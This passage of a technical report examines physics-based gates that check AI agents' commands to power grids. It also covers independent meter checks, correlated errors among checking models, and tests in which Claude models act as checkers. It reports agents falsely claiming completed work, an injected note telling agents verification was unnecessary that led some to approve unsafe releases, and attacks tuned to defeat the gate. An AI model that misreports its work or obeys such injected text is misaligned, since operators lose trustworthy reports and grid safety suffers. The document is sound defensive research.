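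Admissions of failure seem to be more reliable than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which had claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. Operators can reasonably act on an agent's statement that it couldn't check the voltage, even if its statement that the voltage is fine needs separate proof.

When the receiver refuses an output, the next step depends on what it refused. It can mark a bad measurement as missing and let the state estimate use other sensors. It can replace a forecast with a conventional one and widen the margin, or send someone to inspect equipment after a doubtful diagnosis. If an agent claims to have checked the voltage but there is no record of the check, the receiver can run it itself. If the receiver refuses a proposed release, it can leave the limit at 60%, request a new state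 estimate or consider a smaller release.

Most refusals will be mistakes. At the lower base rate in the earlier example, the check rejects 950 unsafe proposals per million and 19,980 safe ones. The check is still worthwhile, because a mistaken refusal costs $200 and an unsafe approval costs $1,000,000. But 21 mistaken refusals for every correct one would add to the pressure to loosen the controls, so the common causes, such as a meter that often reports late, are worth fixing.

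A step budget limits how often an agent can resubmit a refused proposal with small variations, but even a few attempts increase the chance that an unsafe version is approved. If each unsafe variation had an independent 5% chance of approval, at least one of five would be approved about 23% of the time. The receiver should ask for new evidence, such as a fresh reading, before it reconsiders the proposal.

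Refusing a request can be riskier than accepting it. Suppose six sites are at 80% when the factory shuts down, and the agent asks to return them to 60%. If the receiver refuses because the latest reading is a little old, the voltage may stay over the limit. Accepting a correct request avoids $1,000,000 in damage, while accepting a mistaken one loses about $200 of solar power. Under the acceptance rule, the receiver should therefore lower the sites' limits unless the probability that the agent is wrong exceeds 0.9998.

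## Checking an action's physical effect before release

A permission check can confirm that a command has the right format and comes from someone who may send it, but it can't show what the command will do to the grid. Even dispatchers with full authority can misjudge that effect. On 4 November 2006, dispatchers at the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a 380-kilovolt line so that a ship could pass. According to a timeline from EPRG (2024), an energy research group at Cambridge, they judged this safe without running the usual analysis. Half an hour later, a neighbouring operator called about a heavily loaded line. The dispatchers coupled a busbar (a conductor that joins several lines at a substation), expecting to cut the current by 80 amperes. They again ran no simulation, and the current rose instead. Protective devices tripped lines in northern Germany, the European grid split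 into three, and more than 15 million households lost supply, as Modern Power Systems reports.

An AI agent can cause an unsafe action by getting a unit wrong. In *GridAnchor*, Bahi and Masrur (2026) simulated a rural feeder run by three agents, which forecast demand and generation, estimated voltages, and set battery and solar output. In the worst case, an error of unit or scale in the output-setting agent's message pushed the highest voltage to 1.067 per unit, with seven buses over the limit of 1.05. No sensor was faulty, and no agent reported an error. Errors injected into the forecasts and voltage estimates did much less harm, with only 3 of 257 leading to an unsafe action. These results are a good reason to check the action itself, just before it reaches the equipment.

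A check can also seem to test an action's physical effect without doing so. *RestoreBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can repair failed power-flow calculations, gives them a tool that rejects an action if the device doesn't exist, is out of service or would leave its permitted range. The tool doesn't calculate the grid's state after the action. On the feeder, such a tool would accept all ten solar releases at once.

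### How the gate works

A physics-based gate simulates an action before releasing the command. For example, an agent might ask to raise six sites from 60% to 80%, a total of 1.2 MW.

1. The gate takes a read-only copy of the latest state estimate, which puts the highest voltage at 1.042. If the estimate is too old, the gate refuses the request.
2. It applies the new export limits to the network twin. The twin should assume that each site produces all the power its new limit allows, even if cloud is holding the output down at the time.
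3. A power-flow solver calculates the new voltage at every bus and the flow on every line.
4. The gate compares each result with its limit. The highest voltage comes out at 1.048, which the permission just allows.
5. If every result is within its limit, the gate releases the command to the SCADA server. If not, it sends nothing to the equipment and gives the operator a list of the limits that the action would break.

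Sometimes the solver finds no solution. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), this happened for 19 of 20 simulated line failures on a 140-bus network. The paper attributes this to the test network and the solver, not the controller. But a solver can fail for numerical reasons or because the grid would collapse, and these cases are hard to distinguish automatically, so the gate should block the action whenever the solver finds no solution.

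The gate can also reduce an unsafe request instead of refusing it. *Grounded, Compute-Efficient LLM Policy Agents for Energy-Poverty Equity* (2026) describes a gate for a simulated 33-bus feeder that scales back power injections until every voltage and line flow is within its limit. It finds the right amount by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible answers. Given a request for a combined 2 MW from all ten solar sites, the gate would first test 1 MW, which is safe. It would then test 1.5 MW, which raises the voltage above the 1.048 limit, and would eventually settle close to 1.2 MW.

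Bahi and Masrur's system also repairs unsafe actions. It kept every bus within the voltage limits on the test days, but held back 8.9% more renewable power than a controller given the true state of the grid.

A command to a switch can't be scaled down, because a switch is either open or closed. A scaled-down version of any other command is a new command, so it needs its own approval.

### The release rule and its assumptions

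Md Fazley Rafy states the rule formally in *TwinGridShield*, his design for a gate that checks commands from language-model agents to change a generator's output, open a line or cut off load:

G(x, a) = 1 if a is a valid command and f(x, a) is in S, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the estimated state of the grid, a is the proposed action, f(x, a) is the state the twin predicts after the action, and S is the set of safe states. The gate releases the command only when G is 1. A state belongs to S if the network stays connected, the power flow has a solution, no line exceeds its rating, every generator stays within its range, and the load cut off stays within two limits, one for the total and one for critical customers.

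Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside S if three assumptions hold:

- Every request to the equipment passes through the gate.
- The equipment executes only commands that the gate has released.
- The twin exactly predicts every quantity that S depends on.

The proof assumes that the real state matches the prediction and that no other command reaches the equipment. Since the gate releases a command only if the predicted state is in S, the real state is also in S.

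With good access control, an operator can ensure that the assumptions about routes and execution hold. A real grid's voltages can't be predicted exactly, but for a single voltage limit, it is enough to bound how far the prediction can fall below the true voltage. If it is never more than e below, a gate that releases an action only when the predicted voltage is at most 1.05 − e keeps the true voltage at or below 1.05. The 0.002 margin on the example feeder therefore works only if the twin never underestimates the voltage by more than 0.002.

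The guarantee also depends on what the engineers include in S. A gate that checks line flows but not voltages will let through a command that breaks a voltage limit, even if its twin is perfectly accurate.

### Testing the rule on 14 buses

Rafy tested the gate on a standard simulated network with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines and transformers. The twin used DC power flow, a simplified calculation that, despite its name, engineers use for alternating-current grids. It treats every voltage as equal to its nominal value and ignores reactive power. The flow on a line then depends only on the difference in voltage angle (the timing of the alternating voltage) between its two ends:

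flow = b × (θ₁ − θ₂)

where b is a constant for the line, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles at its ends. The equations are linear, so a computer solves them very quickly.

The test had 1,000 trials, each with slightly different loads and one proposed action. In half of them, an attacker had supposedly manipulated the text the agent read. Each of four policies handled the same proposals.

| Policy | What it checks | Unsafe releases in 500 attacked trials | Unsafe releases in all 1,000 trials |
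|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | Nothing | 421 | 461 |
| Schema check | The command's fields and numeric ranges | 421 | 461 |
| Text filter | Visible signs of manipulation in the text | 210 | 250 |
| *TwinGridShield* | The predicted state of the grid | 0 | 0 |

The schema check stopped nothing because every proposal was correctly formed. The text filter caught explicit instructions to override the rules and messages that claimed authority, but missed disguised instructions and altered procedures. It also stopped none of the 40 unsafe proposals in the trials without an attack, because there was no suspicious text to find. The gate caught those too, because its simulation checks an action's physical effect, regardless of why the action is unsafe.

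In the trials without an attack, none of the policies blocked a safe proposal. The gate took less than half a millisecond in 95% of cases, though a larger network or a full AC calculation would take longer.

The test didn't include a language model, so these results don't measure how easily an attacker can manipulate one. The proposals came from a random source, which Rafy set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time under attack and 6% of the time otherwise. The number of releases under the text filter, 210, also depends on the mix of attacks in the test.

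The gate's score of zero was also guaranteed if the gate was programmed correctly, because the scoring used the same DC model, grid state, line ratings and safety limits as the gate to decide which actions were unsafe. As Rafy says, the result shows that the software follows its own rule, not that it would keep a real grid safe.

### When the twin is wrong

A separate test made the gate's information wrong by keeping its original model but scoring its decisions with different loads or lower line ratings. The table shows the share of truly unsafe actions that the gate accepted.

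| Error in the gate's information | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each load wrong by up to this much, in either direction | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| True line ratings lower than assumed by this much | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

Load errors did less damage than rating errors because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out on each line. The rating errors all overstated how much a line could safely carry. If the gate uses a rating of 50 MW for a line whose true rating is 40 MW, it approves every action that would overload the line with 45 MW.

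The gate still didn't reject any safe actions in these tests. Overestimated ratings can't cause such rejections, because an action that respects the true rating also respects a higher one. The operator would therefore see no rise in refusals to warn them that the ratings were too high.

Rafy left out trials in which the grid was unsafe before the action. With ratings 20% too high, this removed 159 of the 1,000 trials. In many of those, a gate using the wrong ratings would presumably have classified the grid as safe before the action.

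Wrong limits are a realistic problem. The *Interim Report* (2006) by UCTE, then the association of European grid operators, says that the protective devices at the two ends of one critical line had different settings, and that E.ON Netz gave no specific attention to the difference. A simulation of the busbar switching could have predicted the line's current correctly and still compared it with the wrong limit.

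A study closer to the solar case uses full AC power flow, which does calculate voltages. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a 123-bus feeder with 26 solar installations and tested gates on 1,654 requests to release solar power that the operator had held back. The gate's twin was separate from the model that represented the real feeder, so the gate's decisions could differ from the scoring. Every request would bring the highest voltage to just below or just above 1.05.

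With correct records and untampered measurements, the gate approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones. None of the unsafe requests it approved exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%. The twin's predictions of the highest voltage had a standard deviation of 0.0008 per unit around the true value. The example feeder's margin of 0.002 per unit is two and a half times that, which seems reasonable as long as the records are correct.

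Xia then introduced ordinary mistakes into the records. The next table shows the percentage of unsafe requests that each version of the gate approved. Bad-data detection is a statistical test that flags measurements inconsistent with each other or with the network model. The gate in the last column approved a request only if the predicted voltage was at least 0.5% below the limit. Each row covers 32 to 98 unsafe requests, so small differences mean little.

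| Mistake in the records | Gate alone | With bad-data detection | With a 0.5% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar unit listed on the wrong phase | 43 | 42 | 13 |
| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Inverter's automatic voltage control off, but listed as on | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Voltage regulator reported one step too low | 19 | 14 | 0 |
| Capacitor bank on, but listed as off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
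| Switches not in their recorded positions | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The worst mistake was a wrong phase label. Most feeders have three phases, each with its own conductor and voltage, and many rooftop solar systems connect to only one. If the records put a system on the wrong phase, the twin adds its power to a conductor that can take more, while the real power goes to a different one.

The formula for the example feeder shows the effect of an impedance error. With the recorded resistance of 0.05, six releases raise the voltage by about 0.006. If the true resistance is 60% higher, they raise it by about 0.009, to 1.051.

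Bad-data detection caught the wrong switch positions because they made the measurements plainly inconsistent with the model. But the gate then rejected every safe request too, until someone corrected the records. Smaller mistakes, such as one wrong phase label, mostly went unnoticed.

The margin rejected 51% of safe requests even when the records were correct. A 1% margin stopped every unsafe approval in the table but also rejected every safe request. These rejection rates are high partly because Xia chose requests so close to the limit. A feeder with more headroom would reject far fewer safe requests, but it would also have less need for an agent that fits in the last few hundred kilowatts. It is probably better to spend money on correcting phase labels and line data than to compensate for their errors with a wide margin.

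### Testing a plan in a simulator

Grid-Agent, from Zhang and colleagues, also tries its plans on a copy of the network before accepting them. A validation agent runs a new analysis to check whether a plan fixed the existing violations without creating others. If the plan didn't help or made things worse, the system restores the copy and a planning agent tries again.

Grid-Agent's sandbox simulation is part of planning, so it mainly helps the agent find a better plan. A gate has to stop a bad command even if the planner never runs a simulation. Grid-Agent could have both a sandbox and a gate.

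The researchers tested six language models from OpenAI and Google on networks of up to 69 buses, some with more than a dozen simultaneous violations. They measured how often each model fixed all the violations, how many actions and attempts it needed, and how long it took. Four models succeeded in every scenario, while the two smallest succeeded in 63% and 44% of them. The fastest model took under six seconds on average.

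These tests measured how well the agents repaired a simulated grid. They didn't measure how often the validation agent would approve a harmful plan or test it with a wrong network model. A 100% success rate therefore can't be compared with *TwinGridShield*'s zero unsafe releases, and neither figure measures what would happen if an operator's records of the grid were wrong.

Grid-Agent does deal with a situation that the strict release rule handles badly. Suppose the feeder's voltage is already 1.056, and the agent asks to lower one site's export limit, which would bring the voltage down to 1.055. The gate blocks the request because the predicted state is still outside S, even though the change would help. With a validation step that checks for improvement, the agent would keep the change and plan the next one. An operator should probably add an exception to the release rule for actions that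 reduce an existing violation without worsening or creating another.

A simulator can also be useful earlier, during training. In *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a language model corrects switching actions, and a simulator checks the corrected actions before another controller trains on them. Breaches of the limits count against the controller during training, but the method does not use the limits to block live commands.

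### What a single steady-state check leaves out

DC power flow can't protect the example feeder. It assumes that every voltage is at its nominal value, so it would predict 1.0 per unit whether the agent released one site or ten. Rafy lists voltage limits among the things his test doesn't cover. Bahi and Masrur use a compromise. They calculate once how much the voltage at each bus responds to power at every other bus, then add up the effects. This is fast and predicts voltages, but it becomes less accurate as the grid moves away from the conditions of the original calculation.

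Even a full AC power flow usually describes only the steady state where the grid settles after a change, not how it gets there. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (2026) asks agents to find faults that make a simulated grid unstable, which requires simulating how the grid changes over time. On a feeder, several devices may react to the same released action, such as inverters that absorb reactive power and regulators that adjust the voltage in steps. Xia's tests held the regulators fixed during each action, so they wouldn't show a regulator pushing the voltage over the limit a minute later.

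A grid can also be within its limits after an action but exceed them at the next failure. Engineers call a grid N-1 secure if it can lose any one component without breaking a limit. According to EPRG, later analysis showed that the German grid would not have been N-1 secure after E.ON Netz switched off the line. To check N-1 security, a gate has to repeat the power-flow calculation for every credible failure. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) uses a quick linear estimate to rank the failures by danger, which avoids running the full calculation for all of them. On the example feeder, the relevant failure is a sudden shutdown of the factory, which would raise the voltage further when six sites are already at 80%.

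Sequences of actions are harder to check because, as with the solar releases, switching actions that are safe individually can be unsafe together. For example, two agents might each open one of the two lines that supply a district. The gate's simulation therefore has to include released commands whose effects are not yet confirmed.

Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a gate that simulated each proposed action one step ahead and refused it if a line would overload. In simulated runs of up to 200 steps with a forced line outage, a learned controller lasted about 50 steps on average without the gate and 158 with it, but peak line loading with the gate still averaged 114% of the limit. When a higher-level controller was added to choose the overall strategy, the gated system lasted all 200 steps and its peak loading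 averaged 85%. The gate refused an average of 23.6 actions per run without the higher-level controller and 0.25 with it.

The paper still contains a note about replacing its figures, so the exact numbers call for some caution. The pattern is plausible, though, because the grid may need someone to act after an outage, and a gate can only refuse bad actions, not propose good ones. Malik also suggests simulating several steps ahead, because an overload can develop after the one step the gate checks.

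## When a second check adds protection

The gates in these tests approved some unsafe actions when their information was wrong, and an obvious remedy is to add a second check. Two checks that each miss 1 unsafe action in 100 will together miss only 1 in 10,000 only if they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely.

A common-cause failure occurs when several components fail because of a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can defeat redundancy, the use of duplicate components so that one can fail without harm. For example, two backup pumps offer little protection if both get their power from the same cable.

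The beta-factor model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose each check misses a share p of unsafe actions, and a fraction β of those misses has a cause that affects both checks. The share of unsafe actions that gets past both is

βp + ((1 − β) × p)²

The first term is the probability that both checks miss an action because of a shared cause, and the second is the probability that both miss it by coincidence. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. Shared causes account for more than 90% of the actions that both checks miss, even though they account for only a tenth of each check's own misses.

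| Share of misses with a common cause | Unsafe actions that get past both checks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 |
| 50% | 1 in 199 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

A second check can still be worth having. In the invented example for the acceptance rule, the operator needed a check that catches about 98% of unsafe proposals. Two checks that each catch 95% would be enough if no more than about a third of their misses had a common cause.

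A third check adds much less protection than the second. If the same 10% of misses affects all three checks, the combined miss rate falls only from 1 in 925 to 1 in 999. Keeping two checks but halving the share of common misses to 5% lowers it to about 1 in 1,700. These figures are illustrative. IGEM, the British professional body for gas engineers, says the basic model applies to pairs and the adjusted values for larger groups are conjecture. Each extra check also adds false rejections. If two checks each refuse 2% of safe requests and both must approve, the system may refuse up to 4%.

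### Programs written separately

The common share is hard to guess, particularly for software. In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to keep it close to zero by having separate teams write versions of the same program, then running them all and taking a majority vote. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written this way fail independently.

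Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If their failures had been independent, then at those failure rates two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. They failed together on 1,255, and eight programs failed at once on two of those tests.

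Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one program tested whether three points lie on a straight line but overlooked one of the two ways this can happen. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed involved programs from both universities, so separating the programmers hadn't prevented them from having the same misconceptions.

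Knight and Leveson warn that their result comes from one small problem and doesn't mean that multiple versions never help. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the entry tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same geometric mistake, even though they came from different companies' agents and used different languages.

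Majority voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one very poor program accounted for more than half of the failures. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173 failures, so voting helped less than the first comparison suggests. Voting is good at removing an outlier like that, but it does little about a mistake that most of the voters share. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 tests.

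Two gates for the solar feeder, written by separate teams, could still fail together. Both teams might forget, for instance, that a voltage regulator can change its setting a minute after a release.

### Language models with the same blind spots

An operator might instead ask a second language model to review the agent's proposal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Upgrading both the agent and its reviewer may therefore reduce their mistakes but increase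 the share they have in common.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a whole panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families read pairs of statements and decided whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and used a standard formula for the number of independent votes:

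n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models, and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 for unrelated errors and 1 if every model errs on the same items. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, n is 2.18. Adding models with the same correlation could not raise n above about 2.6.

When all nine members of the panel agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent voters with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of these items are ambiguous and people disagree about them too, so the gap would probably be smaller for a question with a definite answer, such as a voltage. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports the same problem in another panel, where ten models that judged the quality of answers were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

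Using different models helps more than varying the prompt. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports on programs that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. Voting among five programs from different models achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24%, and changing the prompt made little difference. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs at their maximum size. The best pairing of models didn't beat the best single model.

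A second check can be very valuable even if it usually agrees with the first, as long as it is right in the few cases where the first fails. An average correlation therefore doesn't show whether a particular check is worth adding. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that average measures of independence can miss this value, and looks for it in checks that use a different source of evidence.

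### Different methods, same evidence

A physics gate calculates voltages with a solver, so it is unlikely to repeat a language model's arithmetic mistakes. But the agent and the gate usually start from the same state estimate and network records. If the estimate or the records are wrong, the agent and the gate can both calculate correctly and still get the same wrong voltage.

Xia calls this a shared-evidence failure. His November 2026 preprint, discussed earlier for its physics gate and record errors, is mainly about preventing it. Its key idea is provenance, meaning the sensors, channels and records that a piece of evidence depends on. A feeder's state estimate typically depends on a few SCADA measurements, readings that solar units send through their vendors' cloud services, load forecasts and network records. Everything based on the estimate has the same provenance, including the agent's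 claim, the gate's prediction and a second agent's review of both.

Evidence is independent only with respect to a particular failure. A smart-meter reading that the utility collects over its own network is independent of a vendor's cloud service, but it still depends on the utility's record of which phase the meter is on.

Operators already run bad-data detection on their measurements, but it doesn't solve this problem. The test uses residuals, the differences between each reading and the value the state estimate implies for it. Suppose three neighbouring sensors should show nearly the same voltage but read 1.038, 1.038 and 1.020 per unit. The estimate can't fit all three, so the 1.020 reading has a large residual and the test flags it.

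If several readings are wrong but consistent with each other, the estimate moves to match them and the residuals stay small. Such errors are easier to miss on a local feeder than on a transmission network because few other sensors can contradict the false readings. In Xia's simulation, actual loads differed from the forecasts by about 30%, so a somewhat lower voltage could mean that customers were using more power than expected. The test shows that the readings fit a possible state of the grid, but not that the grid is in that state.

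### The anchored check

Xia proposes recalculating the safety claim from independent measurements. Suppose false data have lowered the estimated voltage at one point to 1.030, and the network twin predicts that a release will raise it by 0.015. The ordinary gate adds these, gets 1.045 and approves the release because the limit is 1.05. A smart meter at the same point reads 1.038. Adding the same rise to that reading gives 1.053, so the gate should refuse.

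This is an anchored check. For every meter it uses, the gate requires

meter reading + predicted rise ≤ voltage limit + tolerance

The tolerance was zero in Xia's main tests. The estimate no longer affects the starting voltage, however wrong it is.

A simpler check would compare the meter with the estimate and raise an alarm if they disagree. In the example they differ by 0.008, only about two and a half times the typical meter error in the simulation. If the alarm threshold were set high enough to avoid frequent false alarms, the check could miss that difference. The anchored check tests only whether the release would be safe if the meter is right, so it doesn't need to establish whether the estimate is wrong.

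Even with this check, the voltage could reach 1.054 after the gate approves the release if the meter reads 0.003 too low and the twin underestimates the rise by 0.001. The check also protects only the places it measures. Xia's gate uses the four meters where it predicts the largest rises. When the gate instead chose the places with the highest estimated voltages, unsafe approvals under false data rose from 3.2% to 15%, because the false data could steer it away from the places that most needed checking.

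The predicted rise still comes from the twin, so it depends on the network records. To test those records, the gate can add a trial step, in which it carries out a quarter or half of the release and measures how much the voltage changes. A constant meter error cancels out because it affects the readings before and after the step equally.

Small trial steps are hard to interpret. On the example feeder, half of the six-site release should raise the voltage by about 0.003. If the true line resistance is 60% higher than recorded, the rise will be nearly 0.005. With meters like those in Xia's simulation, random error in the difference between two readings is about 0.0014, so a single meter could easily miss the discrepancy.

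### Results on the 123-bus feeder

Xia tested these checks on the same simulated feeder and the same 1,654 near-limit requests as the ordinary gate. Each request was for two to five solar systems in one area to export more. Besides the record errors, some cases had false readings from the solar units. All the gates that used smart meters received the same meter readings, so differences between their results came from how they used those readings.

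The table gives the share of unsafe requests approved under false solar data and under a wrong phase label, and the share of safe requests rejected when the information was correct. Every gate in the table also used bad-data detection.

| What the gate adds to its ordinary check | Unsafe approved, false solar data | Unsafe approved, wrong phase label | Safe rejected, correct information |
|---|---|---|---|
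| Nothing | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| A 0.5% margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Anchored check with new readings from the solar units | 82% | 29% | 18% |
| Comparison of smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Anchored check with smart meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Trial step only | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| Anchored check and trial step | 3% | 12% | 22% |

With the false data, the ordinary gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests. Without it, the gate would have rejected 99% of them. Asking the solar units for new readings barely helped because the replies came through the same compromised channel. The anchored check and trial step reduced unsafe approvals to 3.1%. This test included 147 unsafe requests, so the uncertainty is considerable, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 7.3%.

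Together, the checks also rejected 22% of safe requests, all of them within 1% of the voltage limit. Most of those rejections came from the anchored check, which refused 56% of safe requests that would end within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. On the example feeder, six releases would bring the voltage to 1.048, which is within 0.25% of the limit, so a similar check might refuse more than half of such requests even when they are safe. It would rarely refuse safe requests further from the limit, so the operator could reserve it for requests with a small predicted margin.

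More accurate meters would reduce false rejections. When Xia lowered the constant meter error from 0.5% to 0.1%, the anchored check's false rejections fell from 36% to 9%, and its unsafe approvals under false data fell from 4.0% to 1.4%. With sixteen meters instead of four, the combined gate approved only 0.2% of unsafe requests but rejected 37% of safe ones, because any one meter could block a release by reading slightly high.

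Meter readings could also arrive too late. Xia notes that smart meters take minutes to answer a request, and his simulation leaves out this delay. The permission for the example feeder requires a state estimate less than a minute old. A meter reading taken before the factory shut down would be independent of the solar readings but would no longer describe the feeder's current state.

### Why not put the meters into the estimate?

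Xia compared two uses of the same four meters: feeding their readings into the state estimate and using them for the anchored check. The first seems more natural because the state estimate exists to combine imperfect measurements. Xia adjusted both gates to similar rates of false rejection. Under false solar data, the gate with the improved estimate approved 31.9% of unsafe requests, and the anchored check approved 8.4%. The 8.4% is higher than the earlier 3% because the adjustment made the anchored check more lenient.

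The estimate gave the correct readings too little weight because it also included many false readings of similar stated accuracy. The correct readings typically moved the estimate only about 16% of the way back to the truth. In the earlier example, that would change the false 1.030 to about 1.031. Adding the predicted rise gives 1.046, so the gate would still approve the release.

An operator can tell the estimator to trust the solar readings much less. This reduced unsafe approvals to 10.4%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the anchored check's rate. But the operator has to know in advance which channel to distrust and choose how much to distrust it. The anchored check is easier to audit because it is a single sum for each meter.

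Estimation worked better than the anchored check when only one group's solar readings were false. In that case, the estimator that treated solar data as less reliable approved 8.1 percentage points fewer unsafe requests. The other readings were correct and could help to expose the false ones. An operator mainly worried about a single faulty data supplier might therefore do better to improve the estimate.

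### Errors in the records

The combined gate was less effective against record errors than against false data. It reduced unsafe approvals from 24% to 10% when a line's recorded impedance was wrong, and from 12% to 3% when an inverter's automatic voltage control was off but listed as on. Wrong phase labels remained the hardest problem, and the gate still approved 12% of unsafe requests in that case.

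A wrong phase label affects the meter check as well as the twin. The gate uses the utility's records to decide which meter belongs to which phase, so it may check a correct reading against the rise predicted for a different conductor. In these cases, smart meters had little advantage over new readings from the solar units. Anchored checks approved 28% of unsafe requests with the meters and 29% with the solar readings. The solar readings were truthful here, and both kinds of reading depended on the same faulty records.

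The trial step was useful here because it tests the records against the feeder's actual response. It also carries some risk, since the gate has to release power before the test can show whether doing so is safe. Xia sized the step so that the voltage should stay within its limit even if the true rise was 1.5 times the prediction. The step never pushed the voltage over the limit when the records were correct, but it did in 0.1% of simulated cases with a wrong phase label.

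### Attacks fitted to the gate

The false data in these tests targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then simulated an attacker who knew the rules and settings of each gate, including which meters it would read, but couldn't see or alter the meter readings. He tested the attacks on 300 new cases, 143 of them unsafe.

At first, the attacker got 87% of unsafe requests past the anchored check and trial step. The meter readings were independent, but the predicted rise still depended partly on what the solar units reported. Xia changed the calculation to start from the export limits the operator had set. This fixed the weakness and barely changed predictions when the data were correct.

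After the change, the fitted attack got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 11% for an attack aimed at the ordinary gate. The improved estimate let 78% through. Serious violations were rarer. Averaged over repeated meter readings, the combined gate approved 1.7% of the 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

For an operator who expects a capable attacker, 20% is more relevant than 3.1%, and it may still be too low, because the attacker in the test could choose only from a fixed set of methods and a real one might find others. Xia discovered the weakness in the predicted rise only by attacking his own gate, which is a good reason to test a gate this way before relying on it.

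### When agents do the checking

An agent that can read independent meters could make these checks itself. Xia expected agents without a gate to accept false estimates just as the ordinary gate had. He tested three Anthropic models (Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) in 1,500 simulated episodes. The agents could run the state estimator and the twin, read smart meters, try a partial release, and then approve, reduce, reject or escalate a request.

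The agents did much better than expected. They read smart meters in 89% to 100% of episodes without being told to. When the solar data was false, none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the voltage limit, while a simple script that trusted the estimate approved every request. The agents noticed that the meters read higher than the estimate and reduced, rejected or escalated the requested release.

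The attackers in these trials weren't trying to defeat the agents' own checks, and the tools clearly labelled the source of each piece of evidence, which probably helped. The agents were also cautious. When the information was correct and the request was safe, they released only 68% to 76% of the requested power, compared with 96% for the script with Xia's gate.

In one set of trials, a misleading note in the data made some agents less careful. The note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar units, said that verification wasn't necessary. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, but none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. In total, the agents approved three of 87 unsafe requests, and a gate outside the agent could have caught all three.

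Xia also put the checking rules in the prompt. When the phase label was wrong, Haiku's violations fell from four to one out of 23 unsafe requests, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. These counts are too small to show a real difference. The written rules were simpler than the gate's statistical tests, and a script that followed them exactly caused six violations.

The gate worked better on decisions that the agents had made without knowing about it. Across all three models and 330 decisions on unsafe requests, it removed seven violations and added none. One violation remained, in a case with a wrong phase label. Here the agent and the gate had each done some checking separately, so one could catch what the other missed.

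In a further study, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the gate as a tool. In half of the episodes, they could choose whether to use it. In the other half, the system carried out an approval only if the gate had verified exactly that action. Haiku used the tool in 93% of the voluntary episodes, and Sonnet used it in all of them.

| Who made the decision | Violations when the check was optional | Violations when it was required |
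|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that submitted only verified actions | 11 of 164 | 11 of 164 |
| Script that never used the check | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

Requiring the check made no significant difference to the agents because they were already using it. Apart from one trial step that briefly exceeded the limit, all their violations came from actions that the gate had wrongly verified. The requirement matters for a system that skips the check, as the script in the last row shows, although that script released no power once the check was compulsory. The requirement is still a worthwhile precaution, because a future model might skip the check more often or might be persuaded to skip it by a more convincing note. Requiring the check reduced safe release by about 5 percentage points for Haiku and about 2 for Sonnet, and neither drop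 was statistically significant.

The agents also did no better than a script that submitted whatever the gate verified. They could still read four meters of their own, but they could no longer run their own trial steps. Their judgement added little to the gate's, so the two components were in effect relying on one check.

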